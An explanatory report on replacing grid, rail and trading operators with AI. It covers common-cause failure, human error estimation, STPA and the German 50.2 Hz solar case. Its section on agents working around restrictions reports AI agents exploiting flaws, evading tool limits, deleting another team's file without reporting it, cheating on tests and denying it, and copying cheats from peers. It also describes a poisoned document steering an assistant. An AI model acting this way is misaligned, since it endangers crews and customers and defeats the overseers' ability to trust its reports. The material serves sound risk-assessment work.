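# Replacing human operators with AI in critical infrastructure: how risk moves and how to judge the net effect

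## What operators do and how automation moves risk

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, rail, water and financial markets. Most of them depend on operators, people such as grid dispatchers, rail signallers, drivers and traders who watch a system through instruments and control it. The companies that run these systems have automated parts of the work for more than a century, and they have begun to try artificial intelligence (AI) on parts that only people could do before. Replacing operators with AI can make familiar failures rarer, but it can also introduce failures that separate people seldom produce, such as the same mistake at every site in the same minute. Anyone deciding on a replacement therefore needs an estimate of the net risk, which is the risk after the change minus the risk before it.

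### An ordinary hour and an emergency

A power grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so generation has to match demand from second to second. When generation falls short, the frequency of the alternating current drops, and a large enough drop makes power stations disconnect to protect their machinery. Much of a dispatcher's job is watching that balance. NERC's *Situational Awareness for the System Operator* (2017), a guideline from the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, says operators should know the frequency, the state of each generator and the available reserves. Dispatchers spend the rest of an ordinary hour planning. O*NET OnLine's *Power Distributors and Dispatchers*, an entry in a US catalogue of occupations, lists tasks such as estimating load, carrying out energy schedules and writing switching orders, which isolate equipment for a repair crew without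 blacking out customers.

Dispatchers already do all this through software. A system called SCADA collects measurements and sends commands to equipment, and an energy management system calculates the state of the grid and what would happen if part of it failed.

In an emergency, alarms fill the same screens, at a rate of 1,000 an hour according to Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a set of slides from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies. The dispatcher has to find the few that matter, match the situation to a remembered case, test a response in simulation if time allows, and redirect generation. The last resort is load shedding, or cutting off some customers so that the others keep their power. Dispatchers ordered it during the Texas cold spell of February 2021, when demand, by Kroposki's figures, reached 69 gigawatts against the 67 assumed for an extreme winter. Rules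 apply to every step, and the NERC standards alone run to 1,926 pages, according to *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024).

A rail signaller decides which train may enter which stretch of track. In the routine that Network Rail's *What's it like to be a signaller?* describes, an approaching train lights up an indicator in the signal box, and the signaller sets its route, lowers the level crossings, makes sure they are clear and only then clears the signal. Conventional automation also supports this work through interlocking, a mechanism or program that blocks any command to clear two conflicting routes at once. The job changes when something unplanned turns up on the line. Network Rail's *Signallers* gives the example of trespassers, which requires the signaller to stop or slow trains that are already moving. If the equipment fails, signallers can authorise drivers by voice, one at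 a time, to pass a dead signal, which is slow but keeps some trains running.

Traders today mostly oversee programs that place the orders. In an ordinary hour, they compare prices, holdings and losses with the firm's limits. If a program starts buying at absurd prices, the trader has to notice, cancel the open orders, shut the program down and sell whatever it bought, while the loss grows by the second.

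### Separate mistakes and copied mistakes

Operators often make mistakes. They tire, misread displays and forget to mention things at the change of shift. But when a dispatcher in one city misreads a switching order, that is an *independent failure*, meaning that it doesn't make failures at other sites more likely. Operators also differ in experience and temperament, so one may correctly read a situation that a colleague misjudges.

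Copies of a program lack this variety. Given the same input and settings, they tend to go wrong in the same way at any hour. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when several units fail from one shared cause, such as a defect, an input, a setting or a supplier. For example, two control rooms might both schedule too little generation because they bought the same faulty weather forecast. A *fleet-wide failure* is a common-cause failure that hits all or most units running the same system at about the same time, as when an overnight update freezes the dispatch software in every control room that installed it. In a *cascade*, a failure in one unit causes failures in others, which need not share any defect. For example, an overloaded line switches off, its power shifts to neighbouring lines, and they overload in turn. Attackers look for a *single point of compromise*, which is one account,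 supplier, update channel or model that lets them reach many sites, such as a vendor's maintenance password that opens every customer's control system.

Replacing operators with more accurate software can make simultaneous failures more likely if the software errs in several places at once. Suppose two neighbouring control rooms can each help the other in an emergency, and the operators in each misjudge one emergency in 100. If their errors are independent, both rooms fail together in one emergency in 10,000. Now suppose identical software replaces the operators and misjudges only one emergency in 1,000, but always in both rooms at once. The expected number of misjudgements per emergency falls from 0.02 to 0.002, but the chance that both rooms fail together rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. Whether the replacement is worthwhile therefore depends on how much worse it is to lose both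 rooms than to lose one, as well as on the software's accuracy.

Real staffs and real software both fall between these extremes. Dispatchers pass the same certification exam, follow the same standards and, as Choi and colleagues note, reach operational decisions by consensus, so a gap in the training or a bad rule can mislead many of them together. They also share tools, so a fault in a widely used energy management system is a common-cause failure even with a person at every desk. Copies of a program receive different data at different sites and will not always fail together. Copying also makes errors easier to fix, because once engineers have found a correction, it repairs every site, whereas a company has to retrain its people one by one.

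### Countervailing risk and tight coupling

The idea that reducing one risk can raise another is older than AI. In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener studied examples from medicine and environmental regulation. They called the danger a measure is meant to reduce the target risk, and the danger it adds the countervailing risk. They sorted countervailing risks by whether they involve the same type of hazard as the target risk and whether they fall on the same people.

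| Kind | Hazard | People affected | Example from infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same | Customers lose fewer hours of power to dispatchers' mistakes and more to software faults |
| Risk substitution | Different | Same | Passengers face fewer collisions and more hours stranded |
| Risk transfer | Same | Different | Better protection for a city means more frequent power cuts in the countryside |
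| Risk transformation | Different | Different | A trading firm has fewer typing errors, and outside investors face sudden price swings |

*Risk displacement* is a change that lowers one risk while creating or raising another that differs in kind, place or victim. For example, software might end fatigue errors in control rooms but let one bad update stop all of them. Both failures can cause blackouts, but the size of a blackout changes the kind of harm it does. After a local blackout, neighbouring areas send power and crews, but after a region-wide one there may be no neighbour able to help.

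Graham and Wiener wanted decision-makers to weigh target risks against countervailing risks, not to leave target risks alone, and to look for "risk-superior moves" that lower both. They also observed that decision-makers tend to overlook countervailing risks when the people who would bear them have no voice in the decision.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow, a sociologist who had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, classed systems by two properties. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly, with little slack and few substitutes, so nobody can pause the process to think. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have serious accidents, however careful its staff. He considered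 power grids and railways tightly coupled but rated their interactions as fairly predictable. Identical software at many sites may make those interactions less predictable, because it links control rooms that share no wires or track.

Perrow's critics include Todd La Porte and other researchers at Berkeley, who studied air traffic control, aircraft carriers and a large electric utility, and found organisations that ran hazardous systems with remarkably few accidents. Kroposki's slides list the habits usually credited for this, including constant attention to possible failure, reluctance to simplify and deference to whoever knows most. These are human habits, so a company that removes its operators has to explain what will serve the same purpose.

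### Four degrees of replacement

"Replacing the operator" can mean four different arrangements. When a power line is close to overload, for example, an AI that *advises* recommends lowering a power station's output, and the dispatcher decides whether to enter the command. An AI that *acts after approval* prepares the command and sends it once the dispatcher agrees. An AI that *acts under supervision* sends the command immediately, while a dispatcher watches and can stop or reverse it. An AI that *acts alone* sends the command, and nobody is assigned to watch. In the last three arrangements, the system is an AI agent, meaning that it takes actions through software tools as well as giving advice.

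The degree of automation is specific to a task, so one product can sort alarms alone and only advise on load shedding. The degree can also change without anyone intending it. At 1,000 alarms an hour, a dispatcher who had to approve a response to each would have 3.6 seconds per alarm, which is hardly enough for a check. Supervision fails in a similar way when the system acts faster than a person can react, or when the supervisor has lost the skill to step in. Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss of skill in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Common-cause failure is still possible when the system only advises, because dispatchers in many control rooms may follow the same wrong recommendation.

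### Control rooms in late 2026

Grid companies still use AI mostly for tasks other than controlling the grid. In an International Energy Agency survey that CSIS, a Washington think tank, cites in *AI for the Grid*, 70 percent of grid companies reported using AI for asset management and planning, and 23 percent for daily operations such as load forecasting. The companies were sceptical of relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred to keep it in an advisory role.

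The research tools follow that preference. eGridGPT, which Choi and colleagues built around a language model, combines a dispatcher's question with live grid data, drafts possible actions and tests them in a digital twin (a simulation that mirrors the real grid). The dispatcher can add complications, such as a lost communication link. A filter then discards options that would cause a major outage, and the dispatcher chooses among the rest. The software cannot carry out its own suggestions. A companion tool for alarms, described in Kroposki's slides, comes closer to acting. It proposes restarting a data link, rerunning a power-flow calculation and redispatching generators, with a yes-or-no question to the dispatcher each time. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026), by the project's engineering lead, still describes the role of AI as assisting the operator. The hurdles it lists include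 a shortage of training data and extreme events that no model has trained on.

GridMind, from Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, is further from live equipment. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes it as an early prototype. Its language-model agents interpret a request and pass the calculation to conventional engineering software, which returns the numbers. On a standard test grid with 118 connection points, all six language models tested succeeded every time. This is evidence that the models can call the right tool, but little evidence of how they would perform during a storm on a real network. Every model relied on the same calculating software, so a fault in it would have affected all six. "GridMind doesn't replace operators; it empowers them," says the computational mathematician Kibaek Kim in the laboratory's own account, also titled *GridMind*.

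The clearest case of daily use comes from a panel at the 2026 meeting of the IEEE Power & Energy Society, an engineers' association. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of that state's grid, has a tool called Genie in production. The company reviews more than 700 new requests a day to take generators or lines out of service, which takes about 40 hours of analysts' time. Each night, Genie checks over 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes and flags anomalies. Events trigger some of its agents automatically, but the agents produce only analysis and warnings, and human reviewers keep the final authority. Khuhro is an executive at the vendor, so the favorable account should be treated with caution. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot*, written while the tool was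 still on trial, confirms that staff tested its agents one at a time because such systems can make things up. The panel's other speakers, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute, presented designs in which agents check the grid and recommend actions while people keep manual control.

None of these American tools changes the state of the grid without a person's approval, but a Chinese pilot apparently does. *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (Xinhua Silk Road, 2026) reports that when solar output surged in Xinchang County on 12 June 2026, an AI dispatch agent "instantly responded" by ordering hydropower units to stop and reconfiguring five local lines. The system uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward. The report mentions no dispatcher approving the commands and doesn't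 make clear whether anyone was supervising. The event involved only medium-voltage lines in one county, which is far short of giving AI control of a national grid. China Daily (2025) describes a more familiar arrangement elsewhere in the province, in which a dispatcher in Jiaxing used an AI decision aid to deal with a line fault during a typhoon.

There is pressure to automate further. Kroposki's outline of the future control room includes "Automation especially in emergency condition", when people have the least time to check it. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to displace human labour gradually and to leave fewer chances to intervene in real time. Inadequate record-keeping is holding adoption back for now. One expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities would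 be unable to trace afterwards what an AI system had done, using what information, and why.

### How far older cases apply to AI

Because AI controls so little infrastructure, most of the evidence on replacing operators in grids, railways and markets comes from conventional automation: relays, interlockings and trading programs that follow rules an engineer wrote. Whether this evidence applies to AI has to be argued case by case. The argument is strong where a failure came from copying or connection. A shared password opens many sites, and a bad setting sent to every unit affects them all, whether the software follows fixed rules or learned them from data. Pendleton and colleagues use this reasoning when they compare AI with the utilities' decision in the 1990s to connect their systems to the internet, which exposed them to decades of cyber threats.

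Failure rates for devices such as relays carry over much less well to learned models. Engineers can test a relay against a written specification, but nobody has a complete list of what a learned model will do with inputs unlike its training data, so a shared defect may stay hidden for longer. However, a model may cope with a situation that no engineer wrote a rule for, where a relay would simply trip. Language models can also answer the same question differently at different times, which might make their errors less uniform, though models with the same training will share its gaps. Driverless taxis are the main precedent for learned software already doing the operator's job, but the comparison is limited because a power grid cannot stop when its software fails to handle a situation, as a car usually can.

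## Describing the job before and after the change

An estimate of net risk begins with how often operators make serious errors now and how much harm those errors cause. Suppose a hypothetical electricity company runs a region from 20 control rooms, each serving 100,000 customers. Each room does 100 critical switching jobs a year. In a typical job, a dispatcher opens and closes switches in a set order to take a line out of service for repair.

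Suppose dispatchers make a serious error in one in 1,000 of these jobs. Each room then has one such error about every ten years, and the region has two a year. If each error cuts off 20,000 customers for two hours, the region loses 40,000 customer-hours per error, or 80,000 a year. Across two million customers, that averages a little under two and a half minutes each per year.

The company is considering having one vendor's AI agent do the switching in all 20 rooms. The agent would plan each job and carry it out while a dispatcher in each room supervises.

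### Estimating how often people err

A dispatcher could work in a control room for a decade without seeing a serious switching error, so the staff of a single room can't tell whether the true rate is one in 1,000 or one in 5,000. Nuclear engineers had the same problem with reactor crews, so they developed human reliability analysis, in which an analyst estimates the chance of an error from the type of task and the working conditions.

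One widely used version, SPAR-H, supports risk models for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its manual, *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method*, separates diagnosis (working out what is happening and what to do about it) from action (carrying out a known procedure). The online summary *SPAR-H* gives nominal error probabilities of one in 100 for diagnosis and one in 1,000 for action. The 20-room example uses the nominal rate for action.

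The analyst then multiplies the nominal probability by eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, written procedures, the quality of screens and controls, fitness for duty, and how the organisation runs its work. According to Boring and Blackman of Idaho National Laboratory, the multipliers typically correspond to nominal, degraded and severely degraded performance. Some factors also have values for better-than-normal conditions. High stress doubles the error probability, and poor training triples it for an action. A poorly trained dispatcher carrying out a switching order under high stress would have an error probability of 0.001 × 2 × 3, or 0.006.

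Multiplication breaks down when conditions are bad enough. Suppose the same dispatcher has to diagnose a fault with barely enough time. The multipliers for a diagnosis are 10 for time, 2 for stress and 10 for poor training, and 0.01 × 200 gives a "probability" of 2. When three or more factors are adverse, SPAR-H analysts use a corrected formula, in which *P₀* is the nominal probability and *F* is the product of the factors:

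*P* = *P₀F* / (*P₀*(*F* − 1) + 1)

The result can never exceed one. For this diagnosis it is 0.67, which means that the dispatcher would probably get it wrong.

The step-by-step guide for NRC analysts ends by adjusting the estimate for dependence between errors and then applying a minimum value. The adjustment matters a great deal in control rooms, where a second person often checks the first. If the checker works independently and misses one error in 100, checking cuts an error rate of one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. But a colleague on the same shift, looking at the same screen, may well be misled by the same thing. For high dependence, SPAR-H analysts put the checker's chance of missing an error at (1 + 0.01)/2, or about one half, so checking removes only about half the errors.

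These calculations look more exact than they are. In the 1990s Barry Kirwan, a British human-factors researcher, asked 30 analysts to apply three older methods to 30 tasks whose true error rates he knew. About 72 percent of their estimates fell within a factor of ten of the true rate. Later, at the Halden simulator in Norway, 13 teams of analysts predicted how 14 reactor crews would cope with the same emergencies, and estimates for a single task could differ by more than a factor of ten. In a follow-up study in the United States, more than one team applied each method, and the teams still disagreed. Ekanem (2013), in *A Model-Based Human Reliability Analysis Methodology (Phoenix Method)*, attributes such variation partly to poor consistency and reproducibility, and to the lack of an explicit model of why people err.

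The data are also borrowed from other settings. The NRC collection behind a newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, combines nuclear operating and simulator records with data from other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgement. A grid company that uses these figures assumes that its dispatchers make errors at rates similar to those of the people in those studies.

An error of a factor of ten in either direction would put the region's annual loss anywhere between 8,000 and 800,000 customer-hours. The company can narrow this range considerably by pooling its own records. Over five years, operators in the 20 rooms complete 10,000 critical jobs and should make about ten serious errors. If ten are observed, the usual 95 percent interval for the expected number runs from about 5 to 18, which corresponds to a yearly loss of roughly 38,000 to 147,000 customer-hours. That range is still wide, but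 narrow enough to be useful. Human reliability analysis is more helpful for comparing conditions, such as a calm afternoon and a storm, and for tasks too rare for the records to give a useful error rate.

### Failures that dispatchers prevented

Incident records leave out much of what dispatchers contribute. If a dispatcher notices that a planner's switching order would black out a hospital and calls to have it corrected, there is usually nothing to report. Erik Hollnagel's *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014) argues more generally that safety management studies accidents closely but neglects the everyday adjustments that keep work from going wrong.

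The omission could reverse the result of an assessment. Suppose, for illustration, that one switching order in 100 reaches the control room with a fault that would cause the usual 40,000 customer-hours of lost supply, and that dispatchers catch every one. They would prevent 20 outages a year, or 800,000 customer-hours of lost supply, which is ten times the loss from their own errors. An agent that made no errors of its own but missed one faulty order in ten would allow two outages a year, or 80,000 customer-hours, the same loss as now. An assessor who had only the incident records would have expected the loss to fall to zero.

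Records can also make dispatchers look better than they are. Dispatchers correct many of their own slips before anyone notices, and staff at a company that punishes errors report fewer of them. Some of the faults that dispatchers catch come from human planners and might disappear if software wrote the orders.

To find the missing events, the company can listen to recorded phone calls, count the orders that changed between draft and execution, and ask repair crews when a dispatcher last stopped them from doing something dangerous. IDHEAS-ECA, as the NRC describes it, divides a human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. These make a good checklist for someone sitting in on a shift. Coordination is the easiest to overlook because much of it happens by telephone and the control software doesn't record it.

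The company can also run the agent in shadow mode, in which it receives every real order and records what it would do, without acting. Staff then compare its choices with the dispatchers'. A year of this would cover 2,000 jobs and, on the assumption above, 20 faulty orders. That is too few to distinguish an agent that catches 95 percent of faulty orders from one that catches 85 percent, but staff could add more by planting faults in old orders. Shadow mode also shows the agent only situations that dispatchers have kept under control. Once the agent's choice differs from theirs, only a simulation can show what would have happened next.

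### A fair comparator

The current staff may be the wrong baseline for the agent, because the company could also improve their tools or install simple automation that follows fixed rules. A rule-based check might block any command that would disconnect the last remaining supply to a group of customers, much as a railway interlocking blocks conflicting routes. If the check stopped half of the serious errors, the region's loss would fall to 40,000 customer-hours a year without any AI, and only improvement on that figure should count as a benefit of the agent. The check could contain a bug that affected all 20 rooms, but engineers can test a short list of rules thoroughly.

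The comparison also has to cover the same jobs. Suppose 90 of a room's 100 yearly jobs are routine. Dispatchers make an error in one in 2,000 routine jobs and about one in 180 difficult ones, so their overall rate is still one in 1,000. If the company gives an agent only the routine jobs and it makes an error in one in 1,500, it will seem better than the dispatchers, although it is worse at the same work. The dispatchers will seem to have become worse, because they have kept the difficult jobs.

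If new solar farms doubled the number of switching jobs over ten years and the error rate stayed the same, the loss would rise to 160,000 customer-hours. It could rise further if the same number of staff had to hurry. The 160,000 figure is the right baseline for an agent that will run for ten years, provided the forecast of extra work is sound and doesn't come only from the vendor.

### Tracing how the agent could go wrong

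Human reliability analysis estimates the probability of known kinds of error. If an AI agent has never been in charge of switching, analysts first need to identify the kinds of error it could make. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is a method for doing this. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, recommend it for systems that contain AI because traditional methods look for broken components, but an AI can cause harm while working exactly as its developers trained it.

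An analyst first lists the losses to prevent. For the switching agent, these are injuries to repair crews, customers without power, and damaged equipment. The analyst then lists the hazards, which are system states that can lead to a loss, such as a live line with people working on it.

The analyst then draws the control loop. The agent is the controller. It sends commands through SCADA to motor-driven switches, and it phones or texts crews to move the switches that have no motor. The switches and crews are the actuators, and the network is the controlled process. Position indicators, current meters and crews' reports are the sensors. The agent uses their information to maintain a picture of which switches are open and which lines are live. Engineers call that picture the process model, and many accidents begin when it differs from the real network. In a second loop above the agent, the dispatcher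 watches the screens and can press stop.

With the loop on paper, the analyst goes through each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| Unsafe action | Example in a switching job |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't send a command that safety requires | It never tells the crew to earth the line, so the line could become live while they work |
| It sends a command that is unsafe in the circumstances | It re-energises a line before the last crew has left |
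| It sends the right command too early, too late or out of order | It opens the main supply before closing the backup, and 20,000 customers lose power |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | It abandons a ten-step job after step six and leaves a town on a single line |

The last step is to look for causes around the loop. An agent might open the main supply too early because a crew had moved the backup switch by hand and nobody had updated the diagram. The switch might have jammed after accepting the command to close, its indicator might have stuck, or the reading might have been a minute old. Or nothing might be broken, and the agent may have learned its sequence from parts of the network where the order of those two steps doesn't matter.

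Each cause implies a design requirement. Separate software could block the command to open the main supply until a fresh measurement shows current flowing through the backup. That would cover all of these causes except a fault in the current meter. The dispatcher's loop should be analyzed the same way. If the agent pauses for two seconds between steps, a dispatcher who needs ten seconds to read the diagram can't stop the second step in time. The design should then either slow the agent down or stop counting the dispatcher as a safeguard.

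STPA gives the company a list of possible failures but not their probabilities, and the list depends on the analyst's imagination. Barrett and colleagues also limit their work to a simple loop with one controller. The switching project has several AI agents and has people and AI share control, and they leave both features for later research.

### What the 20 rooms would share

An analyst could do this exercise correctly for each room and still miss that all 20 loops contain many of the same parts. The company therefore needs a list of everything the rooms would share, with a note of which items they share already, because only the additional sharing counts towards the net risk.

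| Shared item | How one fault could affect every room | Do the rooms share it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It misinterprets an unusual arrangement of switches in the same way everywhere | No |
| Instructions | An edit accidentally deletes the rule about hospitals | Partly, through common rulebooks |
| Data | Every agent receives the same wrong network map or weather forecast | Mostly |
| Credentials | A thief with the agent's login can send commands in any room | Partly, through vendors' maintenance accounts |
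| Cloud service | An outage at one data centre stops all the agents | Seldom for switching |
| Update channel | A faulty or malicious update installs itself overnight | Partly, through existing control software |
| Clock | A security certificate expires everywhere at midnight | Mostly |

The inventory for such a table has to trace each product back to its sources rather than just count suppliers. If the company bought agents from two vendors to avoid dependence on one, both products might still run on the same underlying model or in the same data centre. Contracts should oblige vendors to disclose these sources. The inventory doesn't measure how often shared faults occur, which requires an estimate of the beta factor, the share of a unit's failures that come from a common cause.

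A framework from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, is a useful check on the inventory. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on AI in critical infrastructure and sorted the ways AI changes security risk into five categories. One is *capability emergence*, or what AI newly lets attackers and defenders do. For example, an attacker who once needed an expert in the region's switching procedures might now get much of that expertise from a model, even if the company doesn't use AI.

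*Infiltration pathways* are the ways an attacker can get in through data, models and suppliers. Most of the inventory belongs here, but the framework includes two items that an engineer might leave out. One is the library of manuals and vendor notices that an agent consults during a job. The other is "shadow AI", tools that staff use without approval, such as a public chatbot that a planner asks to draft a switching order.

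*Cross-system propagation* is the spread of a failure to systems outside the control rooms. For example, the maintenance department's software might send out crews based on the agent's record of which lines are dead, without checking it. *Control authority* is whether people can still intervene in time. *Response capacity* is the organisation's ability to detect a failure, contain it and recover. If the agents in all 20 rooms misbehave at three in the morning, someone has to work out why, and the only people who can interpret the model's logs may be vendor employees in another time zone.

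Thapa and colleagues illustrate the framework with an AI assistant at a grid company. An attacker tampers with a document or update the assistant relies on, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks consistent with procedure. The dispatcher, tired of alarms and short of time, accepts it. Other tools then reuse the same false information, which delays the repair. Here the dispatcher has a chance to refuse. With agents acting under supervision in 20 rooms, one altered vendor notice could produce the same wrong command in every room that had a similar job that day.

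The framework concentrates on security, so it is less useful for identifying possible accidents such as the expired certificate. It comes from a qualitative review and can't rank the dangers. The parts about control and response are the most useful to the company, because an inventory of technical components leaves out the people who would have to deal with a failure.

### Agents that work around restrictions

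When an AI agent can't carry out a command, it may look for another way to finish the task, whereas a relay does nothing. Developers have recently reported several cases of this. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its own browsing tool. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact in the cases it had identified. It attributes most of them to "persistence", its term for the model working around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

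Control rooms restrict many actions for good reasons. If the software refuses to energise a line because a crew's safety tag is still on it, the agent should stop and ask. A persistent agent might instead assume somebody forgot to remove the tag and delete it from the database, or energise the line from the other end, where there is no tag. Dispatchers sometimes bypass safeguards too, especially ones that often raise false alarms, but 20 copies of an agent could all learn the same workaround from one update.

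Such actions can also go unnoticed. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026 a Claude model assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked it as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. A wrong switching command that cut off 20,000 people would be noticed within seconds, but a deleted safety tag or a relaxed alarm limit might go unnoticed until somebody relied on that tag or alarm.

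Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, measures how often agents cheat in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It gives them ordinary tasks that they can also complete by cheating, and reports the share of runs in which they do, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst result. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it, which is worryingly similar to clearing another crew's safety tag.

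These percentages can't be compared directly with the dispatchers' one in 1,000, because every scenario in the test contains an opportunity to cheat and most switching jobs presumably don't. The comparison also depends on how often the opportunity arises. If one job in 100 involved a restriction that the agent could get round, the region would have 20 such jobs a year. An agent that cheated in 0.8 percent of them would do it about once in six years, and one that cheated in 4.1 percent a little less than once a year. At 62.8 percent, it would happen about once a month. Not every workaround would cut off customers, but some might kill a crew member, which customer-hours don't measure.

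The choice of model and version therefore matters a great deal. Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon within a week of each other in November 2026, and Gray Swan measured cheating rates of 18.6 percent for Hydrogen and 8.0 percent for Neon. A vendor that switched between them would change the rate by more than a factor of two in all 20 rooms at once. The measurements are also imprecise. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

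Telling an agent to obey the rules reduces cheating but does not stop it. For *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Michael Kouremetis of the security firm Dreadnode ran 22 models once on each of 23 hacking exercises under each of three sets of instructions, and audited all 1,518 runs. Cheating fell from 33.0 percent to 8.5 percent when the instructions listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still passed by cheating under the strictest wording, and four cheated more when told not to. The models also changed their methods, from searching the web for answers to probing the test equipment. Earlier audits of similar exercises had found far less cheating, in one case in only 0.3 percent of the logs, so the measured rate may depend on the auditor's method as much as an estimate of human error depends on the analyst's.

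The company also can't rely on an agent to report what it did. When the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks, all five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). Logs of the agent's commands should therefore come from the switching equipment and the network, where the agent can't edit them.

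Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, some of which could see their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent went on to cheat. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. If the 20 rooms' agents can read one another's job logs, the logs belong in the inventory of shared items, and a supervisor who finds a dangerous workaround should remove it from view as well as mark it wrong. Otherwise the workaround could cascade from room to room.

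Everyday use provides some weaker evidence. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 17.2 percent as destructive actions and 3.4 percent as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports or counted the tasks that went well, so the collection shows what kinds of failure to look for but not how common they are.

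Coding and hacking exercises probably overstate the danger in a well-designed control room. Agents in those tests often have a command line or a web browser, which give them many ways round an obstacle, while a switching agent could have a short list of permitted commands and no way to edit safety tags. But the tests are much too small to show that an agent's error rate is low enough for infrastructure. To be 95 percent confident that an agent gets round restrictions in fewer than one case in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 varied trials without a failure, and repeating one scenario five times counts for less than running five different ones.

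The company can run those trials itself. Its engineers can put the agent in the dispatchers' training simulator, block commands, leave tags in place and send faulty orders, then count how often the agent stops and asks. They should repeat the trials whenever the vendor changes the model. Dispatchers can face the same situations, though in far fewer trials, so that the company can compare the agent with people's measured behaviour under pressure instead of assuming that people follow every rule.

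## Power grids: identical settings and shared passwords

A simulator trial that tests how one agent responds to a blocked command can't show what happens to a grid when thousands of machines respond the same way within a second, or when one intruder can reach dozens of sites. Cases from Germany, Poland and Spain offer some evidence on this, although all involved conventional automation.

### One frequency limit in 315,000 solar installations

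The electricity grid of continental Europe stretches from Portugal to Turkey, and its frequency is practically the same everywhere. The target is 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles a second. A shortage of generation lowers the frequency and a surplus raises it. Grid companies hold generating capacity in reserve to return it to the target.

Solar panels produce direct current, so each installation needs an inverter to convert it to alternating current. Until 2011, German rules required inverters on local low-voltage networks to disconnect as soon as the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This was for safety, because solar panels can keep a street's wires live without anyone knowing after a fault cuts the street off from the main grid. An abnormal frequency is one sign that this has happened. But ENTSO-E's *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014), a study by the association of European grid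 companies, warned that a threshold shared by many units could endanger the whole interconnected system.

The rule was harmless for a single inverter. It even helped a little, because a farmer's panels switched off when there was too much power on the grid. But the *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), by network operators and the solar industry, counted about 315,000 installations of more than 10 kilowatts that had gone into service since September 2005. Their combined capacity was about 9 gigawatts. On a sunny day, a slight surplus of power could make them all switch off at once, causing a severe shortage. The German economics ministry's *Grid-related ancillary services* compares the loss to that of 9 to 13 large power stations and says that the reserves of the entire European grid could cover only 3 gigawatts.

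Dividing the reserve by the average installation size suggests that the rule became dangerous at roughly 100,000 installations running at full output. Germany passed that number without any change to the individual inverters, so an engineer who tested one would still have found that it worked as the rule required. Buying from a dozen manufacturers would have given no protection, because they all built to the same rule.

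A disturbance well short of a catastrophe could have pushed the frequency to the threshold. In ENTSO-E's simulations, a sudden loss of 2 gigawatts of demand was quite likely to push the frequency to a critical value if it was already 0.05 to 0.1 Hz away from 50 Hz. Deviations of more than 0.1 Hz were becoming more common.

There was a similar problem at low frequencies. Many wind farms, biomass plants, small hydroelectric plants and combined heat and power plants, with a total capacity of 27 gigawatts according to BMWi, were set to disconnect at 49.5 Hz. Unlike at the upper limit, even the first disconnection would do harm, because a low frequency means that the grid is already short of power. If the solar installations disconnected at 50.2 Hz, the resulting shortage could also pull the frequency down to 49.5 Hz and disconnect these plants, so a common-cause failure could start a cascade.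 ENTSO-E found that, until engineers had corrected enough of the settings, the frequency could fall too fast for the first stage of automatic load shedding to stop it.

Engineers had two ways to correct the solar installations. Some inverters could reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose. Others could only switch off, so the plan was to give different types different shutoff frequencies. If nine groups of 1 gigawatt each switch off at slightly different frequencies, and the grid has a surplus of 2 gigawatts, the frequency should stop rising once two groups have switched off, and the other seven can keep running. The study also set conditions for reconnecting, such as waiting 60 seconds after the frequency had fallen to 50.05 Hz.

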